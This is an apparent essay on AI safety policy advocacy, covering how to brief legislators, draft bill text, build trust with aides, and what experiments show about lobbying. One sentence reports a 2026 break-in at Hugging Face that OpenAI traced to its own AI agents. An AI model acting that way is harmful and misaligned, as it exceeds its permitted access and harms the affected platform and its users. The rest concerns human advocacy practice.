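Wasil's main document in 2023 was a federal consultation response of more than 20 pages, and he wishes he had written something much shorter. Halfway through his meetings he started bringing a printed page that introduced his organisation and summarised its ideas.

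Zelizer's doctoral thesis, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), reproduces a one-page briefing that state legislators received on a real bill. It names the sponsors, then gives an overview, the current law, the problem, the solution and the cost. The state's university scholarships ran out after a set number of course credits, and military training courses counted towards the limit, so a student could lose two semesters of support. The bill would have exempted those courses, at a cost of at least $200,000 a year. Zelizer thinks the bill probably failed because of this cost. If an advocate leaves the cost out of a briefing, someone less friendly to the proposal will ask about it later.

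Advocates who draft bill text have to answer questions that a summary can skip. "Developers should commission independent audits" could mean many things. A draft might read, "At least 30 days before releasing a covered model, a developer shall give the Office a report by an auditor that has received no other payment from the developer in the past two years." The drafter then has to define a covered model and decide which office receives the report. Green-Lowe's group found that congressional staff asked about this second point more than almost anything else in its model bill. The group learned from employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that many AI proposals mention, that the institute doesn't regulate and had no interest in enforcement, so it concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. Small errors of form matter less, because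 Congress's own lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel finish the drafting.

A section-by-section note goes with the text and explains in ordinary language what each part does. For the sentence above, the note would state that the two-year rule keeps out firms that also sell consulting to the developer. An aide can then brief the senator without having to interpret the bill, and the lawyers can check whether the wording does what the author intended.

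The advocate also needs short answers to likely objections. Staffers asked Wasil how the government could regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. An audit proposal will also raise questions about trade secrets and whether enough competent auditors exist. If nobody knows the answer to one of these questions, it's better to say so in writing than to let an opponent point it out.

State legislators often copy language from other bills or from model bills, according to a report on state AI legislation by the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group. Text can therefore also end up in bills its author didn't expect, and small changes made in copying can matter. Legislators sometimes invite comments on a text before they introduce it. In 2026 two members of the US House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a frontier AI bill as a discussion draft, which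 LawAI, a legal research group, describes as a way to get feedback. While the draft was open, a group could send in alternative wording for a particular section. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, which built on that draft, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026).

### Orphaned policies

Many AI proposals never get as far as draft text. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe calls them "orphaned policies", meaning published ideas that nobody is drafting or taking to the people who could adopt them. He listed eleven in 2025. One was a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. Researchers had proposed it in 2020 and worked out something like tax brackets, but nobody had written the clause that a company would add to its charter. Another was compulsory insurance for frontier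 developers, which his own group favoured, but it never settled how much cover to require.

Some of the missing work is narrow research. One proposal would ban autonomous weapons that weigh under 400 grams, to prevent swarms of small machines built to kill people. Green-Lowe thinks the figure comes from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls, and he points out that a 300-gram weapon might serve the same purpose. Someone would have to find a limit with a technical basis before a government could use the proposal. He also asks researchers to be specific about who does what. For example, they could propose that the Department of Energy hire three people to collect annual reports on where certain chips are, rather than write that the government could require owners of advanced chips to register them.

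One reader objected that a field ought to publish far more ideas than it drafts, since some will prove impractical or harmful and should be discarded before the later stages. This is a fair point about any list of eleven ideas, but a weaker defence of how few the field drafts now, because drafting can reveal that an idea is impractical, as Green-Lowe's group found when it looked for a home for its proposed office. Drafting a three-page bill is also cheap compared with lobbying for it. The list is now old, so anyone who wants to adopt one of the eleven should first check whether someone else already has.

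### Raising concern or serving aims officials already hold

Governments' interest in AI safety fell sharply between the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Paris summit of early 2025, where the US vice president said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, an opinion piece published that year in the newsletter Transformer, Whittlestone set out what advocates could do about this. They could try to make officials or the public care more, or they could take the level of interest as given and design proposals that reduce AI risk while also serving aims officials already have.

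The first course assumes that people would care more if they knew more. Whittlestone considers this reasonable up to a point, and Wasil's meetings suggest its limits. Many staffers readily agreed that AI might cause a catastrophe, and some were already worried, but they had no plans to work on it and were glad that somebody else was. More information about the danger would have done little to change their plans, but they might have responded to a proposal that helped with work they already had.

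Whittlestone gives three examples of such proposals. Governments could fund protective technology, such as AI-assisted vaccine development, which would appeal to ministers who want growth and would also help protect against engineered diseases. They could build their own ability to test and track AI systems, which is useful for industrial policy and national security as well as safety. And they could prepare for AI-related emergencies, such as a wave of cyberattacks on power or water systems, which any government would want to be able to withstand.

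She insists that the other benefit must be genuine and warns against using false pretences to get safety measures adopted. One test is whether an official who thinks AI catastrophe is impossible would still get the benefit the advocate promised him for backing the proposal. Crisis preparation passes easily, but an audit law promoted as a boost to innovation probably doesn't, unless its supporters can show that customers buy more from audited developers.

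Giving a false reason is dishonest, and it can also ruin the policy. Legislators amend a bill to suit its stated purpose. If an advocate presents audits only as protection against misleading advertising, a committee may sensibly limit them to advertising claims and drop the tests for dangerous capabilities. She can't then object without admitting her real aim. It is safer to give both reasons and let the official choose which to repeat.

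A milder form of the same problem is to say nothing false but keep quiet about the main worry. Wasil mentioned loss of control over AI as one item in a longer list of threats and seldom dwelt on it. He says he would emphasise it more if he did the meetings again. Staffers had told ControlAI that no parliamentarian would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but by February 2026 more than 100 had. Advocates may overestimate how much they need to soften the message, though signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than voting for an expensive law.

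Whittlestone also recommends preparing policies that can't pass yet, so that they are ready when interest returns. Interest returned in September 2026. Sources told the news outlet Semafor that three senators were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill and might introduce it within a week or so, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The sources said the talks were prompted largely by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared human extinction. A group that began drafting its audit section when that report appeared would have had little chance of getting it into the bill.

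### What experiments show about information

A few political scientists have tested advocacy materials by randomising what legislators receive, whereas advocates usually judge their materials by how meetings feel. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States in late 2021. Some emails told a story, others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type had one version stressing technological competition and another stressing ethics, making six versions in all. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar.

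Engagement meant clicking through to the material, or registering for or attending the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, and the researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well, whatever the legislator's party. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes one of the stories, the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed AI laws.

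These are relative increases, so the absolute differences may be small. If three in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% rise would bring the number to about four. The control email was also mostly about the think tank, so part of the effect may be that offices preferred to read about AI. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had a position to defend. Schiff has since surveyed 129 state legislators for *How new issues become polarized*, which examines whether AI policy is becoming partisan.

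A click shows that someone in the office, quite possibly an intern, was curious, but not that they agreed. A recorded email open is weaker evidence, because some mail programs load tracking images automatically. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) studied messages to state legislators about early childcare and concluded that stories that hold a legislator's attention may even work against the policy.

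Zelizer's thesis measures something closer to a decision. He worked with the Veterans Caucus in the lower house of an unnamed southern state. For each of the 76 legislators who took part, he randomly picked four of 16 veterans' bills, and the legislator got a one-on-one briefing on those four. This produced 1,216 legislator-bill pairs, 304 of them with a briefing. In an interview published as the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he says he held the meetings himself.

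Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimates the effect at 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4). That is an increase of about 60% on a low base, or roughly one extra co-sponsorship for every 19 briefings. The effect came mostly from legislators who often co-sponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Briefings had little effect on other legislators, which fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists gain most from helping allies.

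One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, and its briefing pointed this out. Legislators who heard about the error were 16 points less likely to co-sponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single bill that he picked out afterwards, but the result is a good reason to have a second lawyer read the draft.

A co-sponsorship is a public position that a member may have to defend at the next election. It may also influence colleagues. In *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) argues from two experiments that legislators take cues from one another. But a co-sponsorship doesn't get a bill a hearing or a vote. Only six of the 16 veterans' bills reached the floor, and the others mostly failed because of their cost. The setting was unusually favourable, with a popular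 cause, offices with few staff and no registered lobbyists for veterans. Zelizer doubts that a page of research would move US senators on a subject they already argue about, and AI may now be such a subject.

Who delivers the page may matter as much as its content. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, repeated the experiment in what appears to be the same legislature. A caucus staffer briefed some members, and a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran with good contacts there, gave the same information to others. Legislators co-sponsored 16.3% of bills without a briefing, 13.5% after the advocate's and 26.7% after the staffer's. But by chance the staffer had more of the popular bills. Once the researchers allowed for that, his effect shrank to 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect, so their claim that the staffer succeeded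 where the advocate failed is weaker than it first looks.

Three further experiments in a northeastern state add to the evidence from the advocate's failure. Professional lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators and asked them to tweet support for education funding. In the first two, all of the 200 or so legislators got the request, and adding a page of research on a programme did not make them more likely to tweet about it. In the third, the lobbyist emailed about half of 196 legislators, and none of the 196 tweeted. All four attempts, including the advocate's, came after the bills or budget items had largely taken shape. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they help to draft a bill or win over a gatekeeper. An advocate with a good one-page summary might do best to get it to a trusted aide at that stage and let the aide brief the legislator.

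## Meeting officials and earning their trust

An aide who gets a one-page summary from a stranger has little reason to pass it on. Two people who briefed officials on AI risk have described in detail how they got to know them. Wasil held his 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, when few offices had a settled view on AI. Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers her meetings with British parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. By early 2026 she had given more than 140 briefings. Both describe their own work, and neither says how many emails went unanswered.

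### From a cold email to a returned call

Suppose the advocate with the audit proposal wants to get to know the aide who handles technology for a senator on the Commerce Committee. She first reads the senator's votes and statements and looks up the aide's background. In Britain, she could search Hansard, the official record of debates, for everything an MP has said about AI. Wasil prepared for longer because he had done little policy work. According to the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, he consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, the great majority of whom had never spoken to a congressional staffer. One fairly prominent person told him not to go. He rehearsed with policymakers he already knew, asked them for blunt criticism, and used less important meetings as practice.

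The advocate's email asking for a meeting should be short. In his, Wasil named his employer, described its work in a line or two, and mentioned that he was working on a response to a federal consultation about AI. *Effective Meetings with Policymakers*, a guide from the American Physical Society, recommends offering several possible times and stating any connection to the state or district, because offices want to hear from constituents. If the advocate lives elsewhere, she could bring a supporter who votes there.

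García Martínez advises against treating one or two unanswered messages as a refusal, since success often depends on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She followed up relentlessly but politely, and nobody got angry with her. Some people thanked her. If each email had an independent 15% chance of a reply, five emails would have a 56% chance of getting at least one. The real gain is smaller because some people have no interest in the subject and will ignore every email. García Martínez at first approached only parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Cold emails to the rest worked better than she expected.

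The aide offers half an hour in February. APS suggests stating the request straight after the introductions, making the main points within ten minutes and leaving the rest for questions. That suits a visitor who already knows what to ask for. A visitor who wants to find out what an office thinks can instead start as Wasil did, by asking whether the staffer has any questions about AI. Staffers usually wanted him to start, so he outlined his work and then paused. They asked about extinction, deepfakes and how many companies were building frontier systems.

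The advocate asks whether the senator would ask a witness at next month's hearing about dangerous faults that developers' own tests had missed. The request is small, and the senator can grant it alone. An Australian advocate got a meeting with the assistant defence minister by sending one email, and made a similar request. The advocate asked him to write to the minister in charge of AI and propose an AI safety institute, and he said he would. A month later, an advocate can ask whether an official has kept a specific promise like that.

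The aide then asks how many firms could carry out the audits. The advocate says she doesn't know. Before leaving, she asks whether a colleague of his might be interested, as García Martínez tries to do in every meeting. Two days later she sends the aide a list of the firms she could confirm, marking those that also sell consulting to developers. He then introduces her to someone on the committee's staff. He is taking a small risk, because if she wastes his colleague's time, the colleague will remember that he sent her.

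Few meetings produce a strong ally. Wasil found about four, or roughly one for every 15 meetings. He sent everyone his finished consultation response and wrote personally to the staffers who had shown the most interest. Staff introduced him to two members of Congress.

Four months later, the aide emails the advocate at five in the afternoon. He needs an opinion by morning on another senator's hiring software bill, which defines "AI system" in a way that might cover ordinary spreadsheets. The bill has nothing to do with audits, but she answers that evening. When the aide's office drafts its own audit section in the autumn, he sends it to her before anyone else outside the office.

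Events can help advocates earn trust faster. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* (2026) describes a volunteer who first met a legislator's office before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own AI agents. Because the volunteer had already met the office, they were in a good position to send it reliable coverage and analysis of the incident, while a stranger would have had to compete with everyone else who had an opinion.

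Both sides in the audit example gain something they would otherwise have to pay for. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* argues that legislators need electoral support and useful information, so they give more of their limited time to people who can provide them. The aide gets free expert help and a warning about a definition that might have embarrassed his boss. The advocate learns what the office objects to and sees the text while she can still influence it.

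### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI and had used a chatbot now and then for something like drafting a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for mediocre chicken recipes. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them occupied with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually had two to four, and some members of the House of Lords had none. Hardly anyone in these offices had time to research AI, so a 45-minute briefing where they could ask basic questions was useful to them. Several said they often heard from technology companies about AI's benefits and seldom from anyone about its risks.

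García Martínez relies heavily on named authorities. If she told parliamentarians herself that AI might cause human extinction, she would have to prove it on the spot, and she thinks a policy advisor lacks the standing to do that. Instead, she shows them the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and the list of people who signed it. She explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and she points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some readers notice Bill Gates's name on their own. She explains why the signatories are worried only after she has shown who they are.

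Wasil had helped draft the same sentence before he went to Washington, and he began citing it in meetings when it came out. He later judged his part in it over a hundred times more useful than many of his other projects, though he had expected little from another open letter.

Some parliamentarians reply that chief executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. García Martínez answers that independent scientists share the worry, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to give up valuable shares to do the same. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of hype, but it doesn't show that the signatories are right. Other eminent researchers think they are wrong, notably Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio. It is wise for a briefer to mention LeCun's disagreement, since officials will probably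 hear about it from the next technology company representative they meet.

The rest of the briefing gives the parliamentarian reasons to act and words to use. In a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. The poll shows broad agreement but doesn't measure how much people care. García Martínez also brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first demonstrate safety. She keeps these comparisons brief so that they don't distract from AI. She avoids jargon and dense detail because anyone who supports the campaign will have to explain why without her help. She recommends the line "AI is grown, not built", which means that developers train a system on data rather than writing its abilities line by line.

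She also asks about beliefs that could block agreement. One parliamentarian was sure a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. She recommends asking such a person whether boards always prevent harm. She keeps about 80% of her pitch the same from meeting to meeting and experiments with the rest. Staff are the best people to try new arguments on, because they ask more questions and admit when they are lost.

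Early on, both staff and MPs advised García Martínez against using the word "extinction", and at times she believed them. She kept the word because the experts themselves used it to describe the risk. She now asks how many people a piece of advice comes from, and needs far more evidence to change a central message than to replace an example. This is sensible when advisers are guessing about other people, as these staff and MPs were. But an advocate could also use the same rule to ignore advice she simply dislikes.

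By mid-May 2025, one in three of the 70 parliamentarians she had met, or about 23, had publicly supported the campaign, which also called for targeted regulation of the most powerful systems. Just over a third of those she briefed were MPs, or about 25 of the 650 in the Commons, and nearly a third sat in legislatures that would not vote on a UK-wide AI bill. People who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation, so a campaign that briefed every MP should expect a lower rate. Anyone can check who has declared support, but outsiders have to rely on ControlAI's own figure for how many it asked. Without a comparable campaign, it's also hard to tell how much of the result was due to the method rather than the subject or the timing.

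### Access, liking, credibility and trust

An advocate has access if an official will make time for her, and credibility if he believes what she says about her subject. She has his trust if he will rely on her when a mistake could hurt him, for example by repeating her figure in a hearing or showing her a draft she could leak. An official may also like an advocate without believing her. Advocates tend to call all of this "a good relationship", which makes it easy to mistake a friendly meeting for progress.

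The citizen advocate in the veterans' experiment by Camp and colleagues had plenty of access to legislators. He had interned in the legislature, went to caucus meetings and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, a slightly higher share than the caucus staffer, who met 25 of 29. Yet his briefings had no detectable effect on co-sponsorship (an estimated change of −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1). The researchers suggest that legislators found the non-partisan staffer more credible. That may be right, but chance could also explain the difference in results between the two.

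Officials' politeness makes it hard for advocates to know where they stand. In Camp and colleagues' later experiments, some offices answered the college lobbyists' emails with form letters that thanked them for their views and praised education without taking a position. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of a PauseAI gathering that trained volunteers to lobby, describes meetings with congressional staff as hard to evaluate but seeming to go well, partly because of the questions staff asked. Like Wasil, García Martínez judges meetings by what officials do afterwards, such as supporting the campaign or offering to sponsor an event in Parliament.

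Practitioners largely agree on what earns trust, although nobody has tested their advice by experiment. Accuracy comes first, because an aide who passes on a wrong number will have to correct it in front of his boss and is unlikely to ask the same source again. Admitting ignorance also helps, because it makes the advocate's other answers more believable. APS recommends telling the official you'll find out and then doing so. García Martínez similarly distinguishes confidence from competence. In Parliament, where everyone is trying to persuade somebody, sounding certain is easy and often arouses suspicion.

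Advocates also need to give every party the same message. García Martínez expected meetings with Conservative and Labour politicians to differ a lot, but the differences depended more on people's backgrounds, such as a computing degree, work on a related bill or a child in the technology industry. She warns against changing the message to please anyone, because officials will notice when the versions don't match. Advocates can still choose which true point to begin with, such as national security for one senator and consumer protection for another, as long as both hear the same facts and the same request.

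Unrequested help earns trust because it's hard to fake for long. In the hiring-software example, the advocate spent an evening on a bill she had no stake in, and the aide could check her answer against the text. If she had contacted him only when she needed something, or disappeared once the senator signed a letter, he would have concluded that she was only using him. García Martínez learned a similar lesson when an MP offered to fetch coffee during a short, late meeting. She declined because the queue was long, but her colleague accepted. He later told her that visitors who make time only for their talking points seem to be selling something, so she now accepts such offers.

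Advocates can lose this trust by being careless with what officials tell them in confidence. García Martínez once took notes so frantically that a parliamentarian became uneasy, perhaps because they had said something they didn't want repeated. She now writes down only a few key words. An advocate who quotes a private remark in a newsletter or forwards a draft will probably lose that office's trust, and others will hear about it.

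### What donors get

Wasil and García Martínez got their meetings without offering campaign money. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested how a history of donating affects access. Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them and might have met them anyway, so simply comparing donors with other people wouldn't isolate the effect of donating.

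The researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted members of the House to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. The experiment covered 191 representatives from one party who had not yet co-sponsored the bill. In each district, CREDO found about a dozen of its own members who had given to political campaigns and would attend a meeting, then emailed the representative's scheduler. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar records. In each group, the email to one randomly chosen office described the visitors as local campaign donors, while the emails to the other two described them as local constituents. CREDO sent each office at most two emails and made no phone calls. It never claimed that the visitors had given money to the representative they were asking to meet.

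| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other district staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

The donor label made little difference to whether a meeting happened. About 48% of the supposed donors and 43% of the constituents got one, a gap that could easily be chance. But the label did affect who attended. Visitors met the representative or the chief of staff in 8 of the 64 donor offices (12.5%) and 3 of the 127 constituent offices (2.4%). If the label had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise less than one time in a hundred (p = 0.006). The evidence is weaker for meetings with the representative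 alone (p = 0.07).

Another possible explanation, which Kalla and Broockman acknowledge, is that offices took the mention of donors as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. The experiment also measured access and provides very little evidence about influence. Only nine representatives co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two experimental groups, and some of their offices had never answered the emails.

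In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five US states and found that donors had no advantage. The two results are compatible because the law obliges a city to answer a records request, whereas a representative can choose whom to meet.

### Lobbying over dinner

In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Christian Grose and three colleagues tested whether the place of a meeting matters. A lobbying firm ran the experiment in the 120-member California legislature. The researchers randomly chose a third of the members to be asked to meet in their offices and another third to be asked to meet in a local restaurant. The lobbyist didn't contact the rest. Staff sometimes attended instead of the legislator. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist made the same request, for a social media post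 supporting a state policy.

*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' summary of their results in Good Authority, reports that support among legislators lobbied socially was more than 25 percentage points higher than in either of the other groups. With about 40 legislators in each group, that would be about ten more supporters. Office meetings apparently achieved little. Social lobbying had the strongest effect on legislators who had already taken positions similar to the interest group's and the weakest on those whose politics were far from the group's, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict. The researchers think that people in a restaurant are more relaxed, are interrupted less and have more time to get to know each other.

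The size of the effect is uncertain. Camp and colleagues cite the same experiment as finding a rise of 12 points, or about five legislators. The smaller figure may measure the effect of an invitation and the larger one the effect of actually meeting. That would mean only about half of those invited accepted (12 ÷ 25 = 0.48), whereas Good Authority describes the proportion as quite high. One of the four researchers, Pamela Lopez, is a partner at a lobbying firm, so it would also help if people with no connection to the trade repeated the experiment. Posting on social media is also a small commitment for a legislator.

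Lobbyists evidently think such meetings are worthwhile. Grose and his colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 registered lobbyists in ten states, and 90% of the 316 who replied had lobbied legislators in at least one social setting. An advocate who wants to do the same should check the gift rules first. In the US Congress, for example, a registered lobbyist generally can't buy an aide lunch, though the two can meet in a café and pay separately.

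### Whether honesty and persistence are enough

Advocates for AI safety can more or less get a first meeting by being honest, polite and persistent. Two emails from CREDO on behalf of ordinary constituents got a meeting in 43% of offices, without phone calls or personal contacts. But most of these meetings were with legislative assistants or district staff, and Wasil also had most of his meetings at that level. Money, or the prospect of it, seems to help visitors reach more senior people. A group without donors can partly make up for this through introductions from aides who trust it.

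Persistence also helps less once the official has heard the case. In two successive years Camp and colleagues had a college lobbyist send some legislators a research summary. In the second year, legislators who had received it in neither year posted support for the programmes 2.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for those who had received it once and 1.2% for those who had received it twice. These percentages are based on only about nine posts (two, six and one), so repetition may have had a modest benefit, but the results don't suggest that it did. An aide has more reason to read a follow-up email that answers his question than a second copy of the same summary.

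The restaurant experiment is harder to reconcile with the belief that honesty persuades officials. The lobbyist made the same request in both places and had no obvious reason to be more truthful over dinner, yet the setting changed the result. Honesty still matters, because the experiments measured only a single meeting or a few messages, and dishonesty mostly hurts an advocate later, when the official finds out. Honesty is probably necessary for repeated consultation like that in the audit example, but an honest advocate may still lose to someone the official knows better or needs more.

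### Fellowships in government offices

Another way to give an office expertise is to pay for an expert to work there. TechCongress, which the former congressional aide Travis Moore founded in the mid-2010s, places technologists in congressional offices, typically for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places specialists in AI, biosecurity and other emerging technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The office gets the expert at no cost. If Green-Lowe is right that a typical staffer covers about six policy areas, a fellow who covered only AI could spend about six times as long on it.

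In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working in offices central to the Senate's plans for AI legislation. It traced their funding to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, also paid for much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic AI risk, and had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Critics argued that a wealthy funder was paying to advance its own concerns inside government, and that attention to distant catastrophes would crowd out rules on present harms such as discrimination.

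Horizon replied that it takes no positions on policy and doesn't direct its fellows' work, and that the offices choose and supervise them. Defenders of such programmes add that a legislator with no expert on the staff has to rely on company lobbyists. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

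These replies largely deal with the suspicion that funders give fellows orders, but they are less convincing about the choice of subject. A funder that pays for AI specialists but not housing specialists changes what an office can work on without telling anyone what to think, which is how Hall and Deardorff expect a subsidy to work. Selection can also matter if people who already worry about catastrophic risk are more likely to apply. Offices could reduce the problem by telling visitors who pays a fellow's salary and by keeping fellows away from decisions that affect their funder's other grantees. An outside advocate should treat fellows like any other aide, since they answer to the member and have their own reputations to protect. When their terms end, some become permanent staff and others join the groups that used to brief them, taking their knowledge of the office with them.

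## Learning how decisions are made in practice

A fellow who spends a year in a senator's office learns things that an outsider can't look up. She may learn that the chief of staff says "we'll take a look" when he means no, or that the senator never co-sponsors a bill that one old colleague dislikes. She could easily write down some of what she knows, but she uses the rest without being able to explain exactly how.

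Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called such knowledge tacit. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a face among thousands without being able to explain how they recognise it.

The sociologist Harry Collins later asked what stops people from telling others what they know. In the early 1970s he followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins calls knowledge relational if somebody could write it down but hasn't, perhaps because it is secret or they never realised that others lacked it. Somatic knowledge depends on the body, so a cyclist can understand the physics of balance and still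 fall off. Collective knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up only by spending time with the group. Cycling through traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what local drivers expect.

If a fact simply hasn't been written down, an advocate can get it with one phone call. Advocacy involves little bodily skill in Collins's strict sense, but advocates do learn through repetition to notice when a listener has stopped paying attention, much as people learn to balance. Developing good judgement about a group takes time among its members, and that judgement becomes outdated when they leave.

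Much of what seems like insider knowledge is just unwritten, or written where outsiders don't look. Booth, who went from AI research to the staff of the Senate Banking Committee, gives the example of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The act doesn't mention AI, but it requires lenders to explain why they turn down a loan, and she concludes that this effectively rules out deep learning for such decisions. That may be too strong, since some lenders use explanation software with complex models. Still, an advocate who tells a banking aide that AI is unregulated will seem unprepared.

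### An inventory

The table lists seven things an advocate needs to know or judge. Except for the two senators, the examples are hypothetical.

| Know-how | Example | Mostly learned by |
|---|---|---|
| Which staffer drafts | The technology aide takes the meeting, but a committee lawyer who seldom sees visitors is writing the audit section | Asking the aide who has the current draft |
| Which must-pass bill is open | The defence bill won't reach the floor until autumn, but the committee stopped taking members' requests in spring | Asking, and keeping a calendar |
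| What a member cares about already | Green-Lowe notes that Senator Grassley loves whistleblowers and that Senator Hawley distrusts big technology companies | Reading votes and speeches, then asking staff |
| When to stay silent | An aide says the senator will probably ask the question. The advocate thanks him and stops, because another argument might remind him of an objection | Practice |
| How to read a polite refusal | "She's very interested, let's keep in touch" comes with no date and no task for anybody | Practice, and asking people who have worked there |
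| Whose objection ends a discussion | Five aides criticise a draft and the talk goes on. Then the party leader's aide says her boss "has concerns", and the others put away their pens | Watching the group at work |
| When text is really settled | A draft still invites comments, but two senators have already traded away the audit section | Time in the group, or a friend who is in it |

If an advocate can't tell whether an office has refused or is just busy, she can propose a small next step with a date. A busy aide will usually suggest another date. Votes are a poor guide to whether a bill's text is settled. California's SB 53 gained most of its requirements for developers after the state Senate had passed it unanimously.

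Knowing what officials already care about can get a proposal into a document they were going to write anyway. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship* describes how Greg Segal and Jennifer Erickson campaigned to reform organ donation in the United States. They had data showing that more than 28,000 usable organs a year went unrecovered. Segal began to emphasise kidneys because dialysis accounts for about 1% of the federal budget. Within a year or two, by his account, an executive order on kidney health included a directive on organ donation. Segal's skill was in guessing that this already public budget figure would persuade officials who were worried about spending, although the order of events doesn't prove that it did.

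### Tom Kalil's whiteboard

Tom Kalil got a White House job in 1993, aged 29, with no government experience. He told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*, that he owed his start to volunteering in the policy department of a presidential campaign in 1987. There he learned to understand an unfamiliar issue and find outside advisers before a fixed deadline. He learned a fair amount more on the job, and served Presidents Clinton and Obama for 16 years in total.

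Under Obama, Kalil worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which mostly advises and has little power to give orders. His team turned what it learned into maxims, which his deputy kept on a whiteboard. Kalil explains three of them in Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*.

One maxim is "talk to who owns the paper". Governments act through documents, such as executive orders, bills, proposed rules and calls for research bids. Kalil asked which document somebody would have to write or change, and who had it open on their screen. People who asked how he got lines into the State of the Union address were disappointed to hear that he had talked to the speechwriter. He says the hard part was building a relationship with the speechwriter. The maxim takes seconds to learn, but it doesn't explain how to build that kind of relationship.

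Another maxim is "people never follow up". An official would leave a White House meeting, run into an obstacle and tell nobody, while Kalil's colleagues assumed the work was going well. Officials who heard from the White House only once might also conclude that the matter wasn't a priority. Kalil therefore set aside time at the end of each meeting to agree on the next step, and got in touch if he heard nothing.

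He also made requests easy to grant. If he wanted his boss to press a Cabinet secretary, he drafted the email. If an agency had no expert to run an initiative, he asked whether it could hire one. If it couldn't, he asked whether it would provide a desk and a phone for someone it didn't have to pay.

Advocates need detailed knowledge of what each organisation can easily do. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kalil compares two agencies that fund research. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had a budget of $3.5 billion and dropped projects after about four years, so roughly a quarter of the money, or $875 million, became available each year. Its programme managers pitch their own ideas, so the way to change what DARPA funds is to find a first-rate expert who will move to Washington and pitch one. The National Science Foundation funds subjects such as physics indefinitely,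 so advocates who want it to take up a new subject usually have to get it more money.

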